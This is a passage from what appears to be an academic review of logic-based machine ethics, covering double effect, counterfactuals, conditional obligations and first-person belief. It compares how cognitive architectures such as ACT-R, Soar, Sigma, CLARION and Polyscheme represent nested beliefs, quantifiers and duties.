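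Quantifiers matter in clause 3. Suppose a man plants a bomb to kill some passengers and does not care which. He intends to kill no particular passenger, so a reasoner that checked his intentions one passenger at a time would clear him. To convict him, it has to put "some" inside the intention, so that he intends that some passengers die. Test sentence (c), about the missing key, depended on the same choice of where to put the quantifier, and here that choice changes the moral judgement.

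People's verdicts fit the doctrine of double effect fairly well. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) presented dilemmas in which both acting and not acting would cost lives. Participants' answers were consistent with the doctrine and varied little with gender, age, education or religion within the sample. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) note that moral judgements can change dramatically depending on whether the agent intended the good effect or the bad one.

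### A counterfactual inside a belief

When Govindarajulu and Bringsjord first formalised the doctrine, they left out clause 5. They later split it into two parts, the agent's desire that the situation were different and its belief that in a different situation it would not perform the action. This belief contains a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if things were otherwise.

The "if" of ordinary logic cannot express counterfactuals because it makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. "If John had gone to the doctor, he would not be sick" and "If John had gone to the doctor, he would be a giraffe" would both be true merely because John stayed at home.

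Govindarajulu and Bringsjord replace it with a rule about proofs. To establish "if φ had been true, ψ would have been true", a reasoner looks for some selection of its premises that is consistent with φ and that proves ψ once φ is added. Suppose it has three premises:

1. John did not go to the doctor.
2. John is sick.
3. If John goes to the doctor, he is not sick.

The reasoner sets aside lines 1 and 2, keeps line 3, and adds "John went to the doctor". It can then prove that John is not sick, so the counterfactual holds. When the counterfactual is part of someone's belief, the reasoner may select only from that person's beliefs. Ann can therefore believe that the alarm would have rung if a thief had come in, even though someone has cut the wire.

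The second part of clause 5 becomes

B(I, t, Θ ↪ ¬happens(action(I, α), t + 1))

Here I is the agent, α is the action that the doctrine permits, and ↪ is the counterfactual "if". Θ describes a different situation in which the agent has at least one option that is neither forbidden nor harmful. The belief operator is unchanged, but the formula needs a new connective and rules for using it.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the system on moral dilemmas from their earlier work, where their program derived the desire in clause 5 in about 0.8 seconds and the counterfactual belief in about 8.4 seconds. They also tested it on 16 small problems they wrote, each with 2 to 15 premises. Proving the intended counterfactual took 2.5 seconds on average and 11.1 at most. They then asked the program to prove that a contradiction would have followed, which should be impossible. These attempts averaged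 19.7 seconds, mainly because the program ran until its time limit. The tests show that the method works on small examples. The researchers did not compare its answers with human judgements, which they leave for a larger set of problems.

The rule has a more basic weakness, which is that it requires only that some selection of premises work. In the example about John, the reasoner could keep line 2 instead of line 3. "John is sick" is consistent with "John went to the doctor", and together they prove that John is sick. The rule therefore also supports "if John had gone to the doctor, he would still be sick". The tests could not detect this because each problem paired an intended counterfactual with an absurd one, never with its opposite. Clause 5 has the same weakness. If the agent believes that it is about to act, the reasoner can keep that belief and conclude that the agent would also act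 in the different situation.

A better rule would rank the premises so that the reasoner gave up the fact that John is sick before the general effect of doctors. Philosophers have found it hard to specify a general ranking. David Lewis proposed comparing possible worlds by their similarity to the actual one, but the Rensselaer group rejects possible worlds. So the calculus can state clause 5, but its rules do not reliably determine when the clause is true.

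Many statements of the doctrine of double effect have only four conditions, so someone could drop clause 5 and still accept the doctrine. Counterfactuals would still be hard to avoid in moral talk. "I would have warned you if I had known" is a common excuse, and its "if" part describes a mental state. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also cite a 2014 experiment by Migliore and colleagues, in which people took longer to answer counterfactual questions when the situation had moral content. They take this to suggest that people were doing non-trivial counterfactual reasoning, though people may simply answer moral questions more carefully.

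### Obligations with conditions

The simplest way to formalise "ought" is to put an operator O in front of a sentence, so that O(p) means "it ought to be that p". Standard deontic logic gives this operator two plausible principles. Whatever follows from things that ought to be so ought to be so as well, and two opposite things cannot both be obligatory. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that these principles cause trouble when people neglect their duties. His example carries over to the museum:

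1. Ben ought to check the gallery.
2. It ought to be that if Ben checks the gallery, he tells Cara he is checking it.
3. If Ben does not check the gallery, he ought not to tell Cara he is checking it.
4. Ben does not check the gallery.

Lines 1 and 2 imply that Ben ought to tell Cara he is checking, while lines 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. Yet the four statements are compatible, because they describe a guard who is too lazy to check but should at least not lie about it.

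A modeller might try to avoid the problem by writing line 2 in the form of line 3, as "if Ben checks the gallery, then he ought to tell Cara". But with the "if" of ordinary logic, this sentence follows from line 4 alone, because its first part is false. It would then give no information about Ben's duties.

The operator in the deontic cognitive event calculus makes the condition part of the obligation. O(a, t, φ, χ) means that, at time t, agent a ought to bring about χ if φ holds, where χ must state that a does or does not perform some action. Line 2 becomes a duty to tell Cara on the condition that Ben checks, and line 3 a duty not to tell her on the condition that he does not. The published rules do not combine line 1 with line 2 into an unconditional duty to tell Cara, so Chisholm's contradiction does not arise. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that their operator blocks the standard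 list of such contradictions. But a useful inference is also lost, because people normally conclude that Ben, who ought to check the gallery, also ought to tell Cara.

Other rules in the calculus still cause a problem for the example of lazy Ben. Under one rule, an agent intends to fulfil a duty if he has it, believes he has it and believes that its condition holds. Under another, every intention succeeds, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge is a simplification. So if Ben believes line 1, he checks the gallery, and line 4 is false. These rules make it impossible to knowingly neglect a duty, though doing so is one of the clearest grounds for blame. The group has modelled weakness of will elsewhere, but modelling someone who knows his duty and ignores it requires weaker rules.

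Test sentence (d) was "Ann believes that Ben ought to warn Cara if he knows that Cara wrongly believes every visitor has left." In the calculus it becomes

B(ann, t, O(ben, t, K(ben, t, W), happens(action(ben\*, warn(cara)), t′)))

where W stands for

B(cara, t, ∀x gone(x)) ∧ ¬∀x gone(x)

The variable x ranges over visitors, and gone(x) means that x has left by time t. W means that Cara falsely believes every visitor has left. The star after "ben" marks a first-person thought.

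The place of K matters for blame. If W replaced K(ben, t, W), Ann would think that Ben has the duty whenever Cara is mistaken, whether he knows it or not. On that view, "I didn't know" may reduce his blame, but he has still failed in a duty. On the original view, he had no such duty while he was ignorant, and people argue over this difference.

The calculus cannot directly express that Grace ought to have known what was in the coffee, because an obligation has to concern an action and knowing is not an action. The modeller can write that Grace ought to have read the label, but must decide in advance which check would have been enough.

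### Thoughts about oneself as oneself

Paul's colleagues are discussing a candidate for director, and Paul does not realise that he is the candidate. A more informative description may not help. He could learn that the candidate is the researcher in Room 12 and still do nothing if he has forgotten his room number. To act, he needs the thought "they mean me". Bello and Bringsjord distinguish between information that merely concerns the person who has it and information that represents that person as the subject. A driver on autopilot has plenty of the first kind. She has the second kind when she sees a motorist pulled over by the police and thinks, "I should drive extra carefully now."

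The philosopher John Perry gave the best-known example, which Bello, Licato and Bringsjord retell in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*. Perry follows a trail of sugar through a supermarket, thinking that some shopper with a torn bag is making a mess. When he realises that he is the shopper, he can stop and deal with the bag. His earlier belief was already true and about him, but it gave him no reason to look in his own trolley.

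The calculus marks such thoughts with a star, following the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda. B(paul, t, candidate(paul\*)) means that Paul believes he himself is the candidate. Without the star, the formula attributes to Paul only a belief about someone named Paul. Duties need the same distinction. Suppose the museum's rota requires the deputy custodian to check the gallery, and Ben does not know he has become the deputy. He may know that the deputy ought to check the gallery without thinking "I ought to check the gallery".

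A designer could give a machine a special symbol for itself, which might be enough to represent its own plans. The machine would need more to represent other people's first-person thoughts. If Ann believes Paul has realised that he himself is the candidate, "he himself" has to refer to Paul as Paul thinks of himself, not to Ann. A single symbol meaning "this machine" cannot express that.

In 2015 the Rensselaer group put first-person reasoning into robots. In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues used a puzzle from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Three robots each receive a pill that either has no effect or makes them unable to speak, and none knows which kind it received. A tester then asks each robot which pill it got. In the physical version, taps on sensors in the robots' heads replaced the pills, and the experimenters silenced two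 of the three.

Each robot first tried to prove that it had not received a silencing pill. It lacked the necessary information, so it tried to answer "I don't know". Only one robot made a sound. It heard itself and added this fact to its knowledge:

K(I, t₄, happens(action(I\*, S(I\*, t₄, "I don't know")), t₄))

It already had the information that a silencing pill prevents speech. Since it had spoken, it could now prove that it had not received one, and it corrected its answer.

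The puzzle shows how a first-person fact can lead to a new conclusion. Recognising a voice as one's own is the harder step, and in the simulated version of the test the researchers supplied the result of that step as a formula. A much simpler program could also pass if its designer gave it the rule "if you hear yourself speak, report that you got the harmless pill". Bringsjord thinks the test concerns only the logical structure of self-consciousness, and he does not think the robots are self-conscious.

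### Quick verdicts, blame and excuses

Much moral judgement may need none of this apparatus. *Our multi system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes research that treats moral judgement as rapid, automatic and unconscious intuition. Part of the evidence comes from double effect itself. Most of the people whom Hauser and colleagues tested judged in line with the doctrine but could not give a justification that accounted for their verdicts.

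Cushman and Young (2011) suggest that many such patterns come from how people ordinarily attribute causes and intentions, not from specifically moral principles. On their account, the difference between a means and a side effect influences moral judgement by changing judgements of intention. If people more readily see a harm as intended when it is a means, and judge intended harm more harshly, their verdicts will follow the doctrine even if nobody represents its clauses. A small causal diagram that marks each effect the agent intended might reproduce most of the trolley verdicts without any counterfactual beliefs or beliefs about beliefs.

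Defenders of a richer language can reply that people not only reach verdicts but also assign blame, offer excuses and assess the excuses of others. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, imagines a robot whose only moral rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. A gullible version destroys someone else's tower because the operator falsely claims that the owner gave it to him. A suspicious version stops believing anyone who gives a forbidden order, which makes it useless to an honest operator who has forgotten which tower is which.

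To tell the cheat from the forgetful operator, the robot has to find out whether the operator knows the rule, whether he knows that his command will bring down the tower, and whether he still wants it done. The rule covers every tower that an operator does not own, so representing his knowledge of it requires a quantifier and an obligation inside the modal operator for knowledge, much like test sentence (d). A designer could replace this structure with a yes-or-no entry for "knows the rule" if there were only one rule, but not once people can discuss unfamiliar rules or explain which part of a rule they misunderstood.

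Real excuses vary in the same way. Bello and colleagues discuss a man who plans to call his mother, remembers that he must call his sister first, and dials his mother by mistake. He had intended to call his mother and did so, but not intentionally, because he was unaware of what he was doing. They also discuss Parks, a Canadian who was acquitted of murder after he drove across town and made a deadly attack on his parents-in-law, apparently in his sleep. Bringsjord and colleagues add the case of someone who steals a candy bar under threat of being shot. A fixed list of causes and intended effects could handle any one of these cases if its designer had foreseen it, but people invent new excuses and others understand them.

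Logicists go further and ask for arguments that others can check step by step. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, require this of machines that have to settle moral problems from conflicting reports. This requirement would describe people poorly, since few of Hauser's participants could justify their verdicts. Yet someone who cannot explain her own verdict may still understand "I would have warned you if I had known" and reject it on learning that the speaker did know. To do so, she has to represent what the speaker claims he knew and would have done. An architecture could leave instant verdicts to a simpler mechanism, as long as it also had a format for storing and examining such excuses.

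## What ACT-R, Soar, Sigma and CLARION can represent

People who build cognitive architectures can answer the charge that their systems lack expressiveness by showing how those systems would store the four museum sentences. The first two are fairly easy. ACT-R, Soar, Sigma and CLARION can all record that Ben believes the key is in the drawer, and a modeller can also represent Ann's belief that Ben believes this. Sentences (c) and (d) are harder because they place "some" and "every" inside what somebody knows or believes. The four architectures express general claims mainly through rules, and their formats for stored beliefs cannot contain rules.

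### Four memory formats

An architecture's declarative memory holds facts, and its procedural memory holds rules for acting and thinking. Bello and Bringsjord quote a summary by the architectures' builders, in which declarative knowledge is stored as chunks in ACT-R, triples in Soar, and predicates and conditionals in Sigma. *The Non-Action-Centered Subsystem*, by Helie, Wilson and Sun, describes the part of CLARION that stores general knowledge. The table gives one way to store sentence (a) in each format, though a modeller could choose others.

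| Architecture | Unit of memory | "Ben believes the key is in the drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | A chunk, which has named slots with values | belief-1: holder ben, content place-1; place-1: object key, place drawer |
| Soar | A triple of identifier, attribute and value | (B1, holder, ben), (B1, content, P1), (P1, object, key), (P1, place, drawer) |
| Sigma | A predicate with a number for each combination of arguments | BelievesPlace(ben, key, drawer) = 1 |
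| CLARION | A chunk, which is a list of features | belief-1: (attitude, belief), (holder, ben), (object, key), (place, drawer) |

A slot in an ACT-R chunk can name another chunk, as "content" does here. Soar does the same by using an identifier such as P1 as a value, so its triples form a network. In Sigma, the modeller declares in advance which values each argument can take, and the numbers are often probabilities. A Sigma conditional works like a rule that passes these numbers from one predicate to another. CLARION's chunks are flat lists of features, such as Helie and colleagues' example of a large white table with four legs. Each chunk also has a counterpart in a neural network, where every feature has its own node. Associative rules lead from one or more chunks to one other chunk.

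### Keeping a belief apart from a fact

An ACT-R model that stores sentence (a) can end up treating Ben's belief as true, because place-1 is in the same memory as the facts that the model relies on. A rule that searches memory for the key's location may retrieve place-1 and send the model to the drawer. ACT-R also merges a new chunk with an identical older one. If the model itself once saw the key in the drawer, that memory and the content of Ben's belief will be the same chunk, and thinking about Ben will make the memory easier to retrieve. The modeller can prevent the confusion by adding a slot that marks whose belief the chunk belongs to and rules that check the slot. The slot then functions as a belief operator, provided that every rule takes it into account.

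Soar offers more protection because its rules find things in working memory by following links from the current state, and the only path to P1 runs through Ben's belief. Sigma can keep believed places in a separate predicate, as in the table, but the rules about actual places then do not apply to believed ones, so the modeller has to write each rule twice.

With the encoding in the table, CLARION runs a greater risk because of an otherwise useful mechanism. Besides following rules, it can infer one chunk from another because they are similar. Its default similarity measure divides the number of features the two chunks share by slightly more than the number of features in the inferred chunk. Fido has every feature of a dog, so the chunk for Fido activates the chunk for dogs almost fully, and Fido inherits four legs. An explicit rule that Fido has three legs would take precedence, because rules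 pass on their full strength.

The same similarity calculation gives the wrong result for beliefs. A chunk for the fact that the key is in the drawer has two features, (object, key) and (place, drawer), and Ben's belief has both. The similarity is 2 divided by slightly more than 2, which is nearly 1. CLARION would therefore treat Ben's belief as a special case of that fact, much as it treats Fido as a special case of a dog, and would infer that the key is in the drawer. A modeller can switch off similarity-based reasoning for this task or rename the feature "believed place", but after the renaming CLARION no longer connects Ben's beliefs about places with anything else it has stored about places.

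Sentence (b) adds a layer of belief. ACT-R and Soar can represent it with one more chunk or identifier, with Ann as the holder and Ben's belief as the content, and neither format limits the depth of nesting. An ACT-R buffer, the small store that rules can examine, holds only one chunk, so a model has to fetch Ann's belief, then Ben's, then the location, whereas Soar's rules can match against all of working memory at once. In Sigma, the modeller can define a new predicate with an argument for a second believer, or name beliefs and use the names as arguments. In CLARION, a feature of one chunk could name another chunk, but associative rules only pass activation between whole chunks, so following the name would require an additional mechanism.

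The formats handle the substitution proof about Moe and the knife better, because ACT-R and Soar have no built-in rule that lets two terms for the same thing replace each other. A modeller who stores one symbol for Moe and another for the knife's owner can attach knowledge to either, and the architecture will not transfer it to the other. But when the detective learns that Moe owns the knife, she should conclude that he is the killer, and the model will produce that conclusion only if the modeller has written a rule for it. That rule must check whether the detective knows who owns the knife, because checking only who the owner is would bring back the original mistake.

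### "Some" and "every" inside a belief

Sentence (c) can mean that Ann knows some colleague took the key, or that there is a particular colleague she knows took it. An ACT-R modeller could leave the slot for the taker empty in the first case and fill it with "dan" in the second. This fails when the model has to represent another person's thought, "Ask Ann, she knows who did it." That person doesn't know the name, so the slot has to stay empty even though Ann has someone in mind, and both cases get the same representation.

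A placeholder such as person-17 helps only a little, because it can stand either for nobody in particular or for a definite colleague whose name is missing. The chunks for the two cases match unless a further slot records whether the placeholder belongs inside or outside Ann's knowledge. That slot is just a label, and it gets its meaning from rules that, for instance, let a character expect Ann to question person-17 only when the placeholder stands for a definite colleague.

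Sigma handles this more neatly when everyone knows who the colleagues are. It can represent Ann's uncertainty by giving Dan, Eve and Finn a probability of one-third each, and her knowledge that Dan did it by giving him a probability of 1. But "Ann knows who did it" is true if any one of the three has a probability of 1, and no single set of probabilities can express that. The modeller also has to declare the possible values in advance, so Gus, the new colleague Ann has not heard of, causes the same difficulty as he did for a logic without quantifiers.

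The word "every" shows the limit more clearly. Rules in ACT-R and Soar contain variables, so a rule such as "if x is a visitor, conclude that x has left" applies to every visitor in the model's memory. A Soar rule can also test whether working memory contains a visitor who has not left and, if it finds none, conclude that all the recorded visitors have left. Both methods let a system act on a general claim of its own, but in sentence (d) the claim belongs to Cara, and it is false. The modeller cannot put the rule in the content slot of Cara's belief, because slots hold symbols and chunks. Rules are stored in a separate memory, and the model can run them but cannot inspect them. A list of visitors would not work either, because Cara may not know how many came.

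The modeller therefore has to write an arbitrary symbol such as "every-visitor" in the slot and supply the rules that give it meaning. One rule might mark Cara's belief as wrong when the model detects a visitor in the gallery. Another might predict that she will switch off the lights.

In CLARION, "all flowers are plants" becomes an associative rule from the chunk for flowers to the chunk for plants. Helie and colleagues describe a task in which this format fits human judgement better than strict logic does. People were asked which of two premises better supports the conclusion that all roses are susceptible to thrips, a kind of insect, and 82% preferred "all flowers are susceptible" to "all plants are susceptible". Logically, both premises guarantee the conclusion, since roses are flowers and flowers are plants. CLARION combined rules with similarity and chose the premise about flowers 83%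 of the time. But an associative rule has no separate part meaning "all", so a modeller cannot choose whether "all" applies inside or outside somebody's belief.

Sentence (d) also involves a duty, and none of the four formats has an operator for duties. In ACT-R or Soar, the modeller can create a structure with places for the person, the condition and the action, and write rules for it. CLARION could use an associative rule from the conditions to the duty, but its rules work by degrees. Suppose Ben has a duty to warn Cara under three equally weighted conditions: a visitor remains, Cara believes everyone has left, and Ben knows she is mistaken. If only the first two hold, the duty still receives two-thirds of full activation. CLARION rejects conclusions that fall below a threshold, so the modeller would have to set the threshold above two-thirds for "I didn't know" to count as a complete excuse.

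### The verdict on a two-character story

In a 2016 case study, Bringsjord and colleagues drew two challenges to the expressiveness of cognitive architectures from the story *Double-Minded Man* and its characters. They concluded that CLARION clearly meets these challenges and that ACT-R perhaps does. They concentrated on these two architectures, so their verdict does not extend to Soar or Sigma.

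The ranking is surprising, because CLARION's flat chunks seem less suited to nested beliefs than ACT-R's chunks, which can point to one another. Bringsjord and colleagues attribute CLARION's expressive power partly to its sub-symbolic processing. In *Dual-Process Theories, Cognitive Architectures, and Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Models*, Sun, who designed CLARION, similarly argues that combining neural networks with symbols can make a model more expressive. But on his account, the two levels encode largely the same knowledge in different ways. A second encoding can make a model more flexible and more tolerant of incomplete information, but it is hard to see how it would separate the two halves of sentence (c) if the explicit level did not. Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) go further, arguing that distributed representations, which spread each item over many units of a network, are insufficient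 to explain human cognition.

The favourable verdict may instead depend on structures that a modeller can build from CLARION's chunks. If such structures count in CLARION's favour, they should also count in favour of ACT-R and Soar. Two of the three authors had worked on this subject with CLARION's designer in *Structural representation and reasoning in a hybrid cognitive architecture* (Licato, Sun and Bringsjord, 2014). They knew CLARION well, but a similar result from researchers with no connection to it would be stronger evidence.

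### Programming a richer language

This is the builders' main reply. Architectures are programmable, so a modeller can store formulas of quantified modal logic in memory and write rules that reason with them. In ACT-R, the two halves of sentence (c) might look like this:

- Ann knows that some colleague took the key. know-1: holder ann, content some-1. some-1: variable v, category colleague, body took-1. took-1: agent v, object key.
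- There is a colleague whom Ann knows to have taken it. some-2: variable v, category colleague, body know-2. know-2: holder ann, content took-1.

In the first version the chunk for "knows" points to the chunk for "some", and in the second the pointer runs the other way, so the two thoughts stay distinct. Sentence (d) takes nine chunks, one each for Ann's belief, Ben's duty, Ben's knowledge, "and", Cara's belief, "every", "gone", "not" and the warning. None of this requires a change to ACT-R, but the modeller has to write the rules for drawing inferences from the chunk for "every", which amounts to building a theorem prover inside the architecture.

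A builder who replies in this way has shown that the system can hold sentence (d), but has not yet explained how people do, since the same method could encode logics that no human uses. ACT-R is a theory of the mind because retrieving something from its memory takes time and sometimes fails. A model that fetches nine chunks one after another therefore implies something about how long people need to understand sentence (d), and about the mistakes they make when one chunk does not come to mind. For example, someone might remember that Ben should warn Cara but forget that he has this duty only if he knows of her mistake. Experimenters could check such predictions, which do not follow from the mere fact that the architecture is programmable.

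Bello and Bringsjord reject the appeal to programming altogether, in an argument against the "standard model of the mind" that John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed in 2017. The three work mainly on Soar, ACT-R and Sigma respectively, and they based their proposal on the claim that these architectures have converged on the same components: a working memory that connects perception and action with two long-term memories, one for facts and one for rules. They now call the model the Common Model of Cognition, as in their 2022 article for Social Science Space.

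Bello and Bringsjord direct their challenge about multiplying by 1 at this claim, and they find no theorem in the proposal that would meet it. They also don't accept matching programs as a substitute, because program equivalence is undecidable in general.

That last point establishes little about sentence (d). The undecidability result means that no single procedure gives the right answer for every pair of programs. People can still prove that two particular programs agree, and programmers often do. The result is even further from showing that a given system cannot represent a given sentence. The nine chunks above follow the structure of the formula part by part, and a reader can see that a different formula would produce different chunks.

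The theorem that Bello and Bringsjord ask for would also not show whether these architectures are expressive enough for moral and social reasoning. It would show that three formats can express the same law, but that could be true even if all three were too limited. Their example comes from arithmetic and needs one "every" and no mental states, so an architecture could express it and still be unable to represent a belief of Cara's that contains "every".

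The demand for a proof does expose a gap. In ACT-R, the natural way to capture the law that n × 1 = n is a rule: if the goal is to multiply n by 1, answer n. This rule is an instruction, which is neither true nor false, so no formula can imply it. The modeller could instead write the law as a set of linked chunks, but their meaning depends on the rules that use them, and another modeller might use them differently. Logicians give their languages a semantics, or at least a fixed set of inference rules, that settles what each sentence means in every application. Until the architectures' builders do the same for their formats, a claim that two architectures can express the same thought has to rely on comparing individual models.

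The builders might also say that thoughts about other minds belong in the knowledge a modeller adds, not in the architecture. Bello and Bringsjord consider this reply in connection with consciousness, which they think the standard model wrongly leaves out. They answer that the model comes with an implicit promise that architecture plus knowledge and skills is enough for higher cognition. They add that consciousness is a property of mental states and of whole persons, so nobody can supply it as knowledge. This second argument does not apply to nested beliefs, because a belief about what Ben believes is ordinary knowledge that a modeller can add. The promise still applies, however, and the builders can keep it only by producing models that handle such beliefs.

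### Moral and social models so far

The existing models give little evidence either way, because few of them attempt anything like sentence (c) or (d). An early proposal was based on LIDA, Stan Franklin's architecture, in which many specialised processes compete for attention and the system broadcasts the winner's content to all the others. Wallach, Franklin and Allen argue in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* that many moral decisions can use the same mechanisms as other decisions. LIDA selects an action five to ten times a second, and harder decisions take many of these cycles. Feelings, rules and virtues can all influence the outcome.

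Wallach and colleagues describe how such a system might work but do not test one. They think full moral agency probably requires a sense of self and a theory of mind, and they expect a complete model to explain how the system represents both. They also acknowledge that no computer system at the time could make sophisticated moral decisions.

Working systems have been much narrower. Hajdas's (2025) bachelor's thesis from Delft, *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?*, surveys nine, each with a different architecture. Six are most relevant here.

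| Architecture | What the system decides | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| CLARION | How permissible it is to kill one person to save others in trolley cases | Comparison with human ratings and response times |
| ACT-R | Which prepared line to use in a persuasive conversation, for example about masks | Questionnaires from 64 people |
| Soar | Whether to grant, adjust or refuse a family member's request for food | Whether it picked the option with the highest score |
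| LIDA | Whether to interrupt a patient's meal to answer a call | A simulation, with no reported evaluation method |
| DIARC, for robots | Whether to photograph people in a bathroom while enforcing social distancing | Whether the robot refused |
| ARCADIA, built around attention | Whether to resist a forbidden yellow key and bring a green one to base | Whether it brought the green key |

Bretz and Sun's CLARION study offers the closest comparison with human judgement. They built two models of how people rate trolley cases. One treated moral judgement as a conflict between emotion and reason, and it failed on the less personal dilemmas. The other used CLARION's account of human motives and reproduced all the main features of the human ratings. This is good evidence that an architecture can model quick moral verdicts, but the study did not test excuses, where people have to consider what one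 person knew about another's mistake.

Bello, one of the critics, helped build the ARCADIA model of self-control. Its designers had to specify in advance that picking up the yellow key conflicts with carrying the green one. So his system, like the others, depends on a modeller who knows beforehand which distinctions will matter. According to Hajdas, the CLARION model is one of only two among the nine models whose developers compared its output numerically with people's.

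The survey does not cover two other well-known efforts. One is MoralDM, which Morteza Dehghani, Kenneth Forbus and colleagues presented in 2008. It converts dilemmas written in simplified English into logical statements, then reasons from general principles and by analogy with cases it has already solved. In a typical dilemma, sending a food convoy to a different refugee camp would save a thousand people but let a hundred die at the first camp. Many people refuse on principle to cause those deaths, and MoralDM imitates them by treating differences in numbers as unimportant unless they are very large. Its tests used a small set of dilemmas from psychology experiments. These dilemmas depend on outcomes and on which trade-offs people refuse to make, and they do not require the program to work out what one character believes about another.

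The second is ICARUS, Pat Langley's architecture, which recognises situations using defined concepts and acts on them through stored skills. In 2011 Wayne Iba and Langley explored how these general mechanisms might support moral reasoning. ICARUS defines its concepts with variables, so it can apply a general principle to a new case. As in ACT-R and Soar, this generality belongs to the system's own definitions. It does not by itself let the system attribute a general belief to someone else.

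Langley and colleagues came closer to meeting the critics' demand with a program for social planning, which means reaching a goal by changing what other people believe or want. Pearce and colleagues described the program in 2014 and tested it on social scenarios that included deception. It represents beliefs about beliefs, so in the museum example it could plan how to make Cara believe that Ann believes the key is missing.

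Peveler and colleagues praise this planner but object that its belief operators apply only to formulas without unrestricted quantifiers, and that it lacks operators for knowledge and other attitudes. They give the example of a room in which nobody believes that the room is empty:

¬∃x (In(x) ∧ B(x, ¬∃y In(y)))

The claim "everyone in the room believes the room is empty" has two quantifiers. The first ranges over the people in the room, and the second, implied by "empty", is inside what each of them believes. A planner without quantifiers could check the claim person by person if it had a fixed list of people and a single symbol for "the room is empty". It could not state the claim for a room whose occupants are not yet listed.

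Peveler and colleagues' demonstration of their own, richer system was hardly larger than those in the survey. It involved three blocks, a table and two people, one of whom moved a block while the other was out of the room. The system correctly reported where each person believed the block to be, which requires no more expressiveness than sentence (a).

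## The case for simulating another mind instead of describing it

Peveler and colleagues built software for a meeting room that works out where an absent person thinks a block is by proving statements about her beliefs. Supporters of simulation think people usually use a simpler method. On this view, people predict where Sally will look for her toy by imagining themselves in her place and reasoning as they normally would.

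The rival account, which psychologists call the theory theory, holds that a child predicts what people will do by applying laws about the mind, such as "people look for a thing where they believe it is". The child therefore needs thoughts of the form "Sally believes that the toy is in the basket". A child who simulates Sally needs only the thought "the toy is in the basket", which she has while imagining that she is Sally. An architecture that worked this way would have to keep imagined situations separate from the real one, as it must anyway for planning and make-believe, but it would need no special logic of belief.

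Bello, Bignoli and Cassimatis defended a version of this view in their 2007 paper *Attention and Association Explain the Emergence of Reasoning About False Beliefs*. They ask how the theory theory can explain the enormous number of beliefs that people attribute to strangers. A simulator handles strangers easily because it starts from its own beliefs. It also avoids a fault of the deontic cognitive event calculus, whose agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. A simulator attributes to Sally only the conclusions it reaches itself, and if it needs a minute to reach one, it has reason to expect that she will too.

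### How Polyscheme predicts where Sue will look

Bello and his co-authors built their model in Polyscheme, an architecture in which specialised reasoners keep their own data formats and communicate through a single focus of attention. The reasoners share a language in which each statement specifies a time and a world. For example, Location(cookie, jarA, t1, R) means that the cookie is in jar A at time t1 in R, the real world as Polyscheme perceives it. The system also grades the evidence for and against each statement, from "certainly" down to "unknown".

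In the model's version of the false-belief task, Sue sees a cookie in jar A and goes outside. While she is gone, the cookie moves to jar B, and Polyscheme detects the move. Polyscheme then infers where Sue thinks the cookie is.

1. It recognises Sue as an agent and opens an imagined world, w.
2. It makes the statement "I am Sue" true in w.
3. It carries its beliefs about the real world over into w by default, with slightly weaker evidence. A fact that is certain in R becomes very likely in w, so a conflicting fact can replace it without causing a contradiction.
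4. It notices that it can see the cookie in jar B and that Sue cannot. It turns its attention to what Sue could see, drops jar B from w, and infers that the cookie is still in jar A, because things usually stay where they are.
5. In w, the cookie is in jar A. A person who wants a thing reaches for it where it is, so Sue will reach for jar A.

*Introspection and Mindreading as Mental Simulation* (Bello and Guarini, 2010) generalises step 4 into a rule that cancels, in the imagined world w, anything that holds of the simulator but not of the other person. The paper also explains that when Polyscheme needs a fact that w lacks, it looks the fact up in the parent world, which here is R. The imagined world therefore stores only what is different about Sue, and her knowledge that New York lies north of Washington comes from R.

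Bello and Cassimatis (2006) concluded from an earlier Polyscheme model, in *Developmental Accounts of Theory-of-Mind Acquisition*, that a child can pass the false-belief task without explicitly representing beliefs. They point out that in the imagined world, the cookie is just a cookie in a different place. This is persuasive when the task is to predict what someone will do, but a child who has to judge that Sue's belief was careless must think about the belief itself. The model also needs a link, called MindOf, between the imagined world and its owner, so "true in Sue's world" functions much like "Sue believes that".

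The two approaches differ in where the beliefs come from. A logicist has to derive each of Sue's beliefs from what she saw or heard, whereas a simulator gives her all of its own beliefs and then removes some. The simulator's typical error is therefore to credit her with too many. For example, if the detective does not know that Moe owns the knife but the simulator does, the simulator will carry "Moe is the owner" over into her world, and the imagined detective will solve the case. This is the same mistake as in the substitution proof, but here it results from failing to block a fact. A rule about lines of sight cannot block this fact, since the detective may see both Moe and the knife clearly.

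Bello and Guarini acknowledge that no account of simulation clearly explains how the simulator selects its pretend beliefs. Their rule works well when two people differ in what they can see. People also differ in what they have heard, forgotten or taken for granted, and a simulator needs knowledge of all this before it can start. Bello and his 2007 co-authors accept that their model combines simulation with explicit rules about sight and the persistence of objects, so it contains a little theory.

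### Why younger children give the wrong answer

According to the 2007 account, three-year-olds already know all the rules four-year-olds do. They set up the imagined world and carry their own beliefs into it, but they do not attend to what Sue could see, so the cookie stays in jar B in that world. They learn from wrong predictions. Whenever a prediction fails, Polyscheme records which statements were true, and differences in line of sight recur in these records. It then learns to resolve such conflicts in favour of the statement that mentions the other person. Bello and colleagues suspect that children learn this late because they rarely have to predict the actions of someone whose view differs from their own.

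The 2006 model explains the same change differently. In this model, the younger child predicts that people will look for a thing where they have seen it, while the older child predicts that they will look where it is "in their mind". To make this change, the child learns a rule about blocked perception, modifies her rule about action, and starts using imagined worlds for other people's minds. Two of the same researchers produced both explanations within a year, one involving new knowledge and the other only attention. Neither paper compares the model's scores with children's, so the models show that simulation could produce the change, but not which explanation is right.

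### Two models with data

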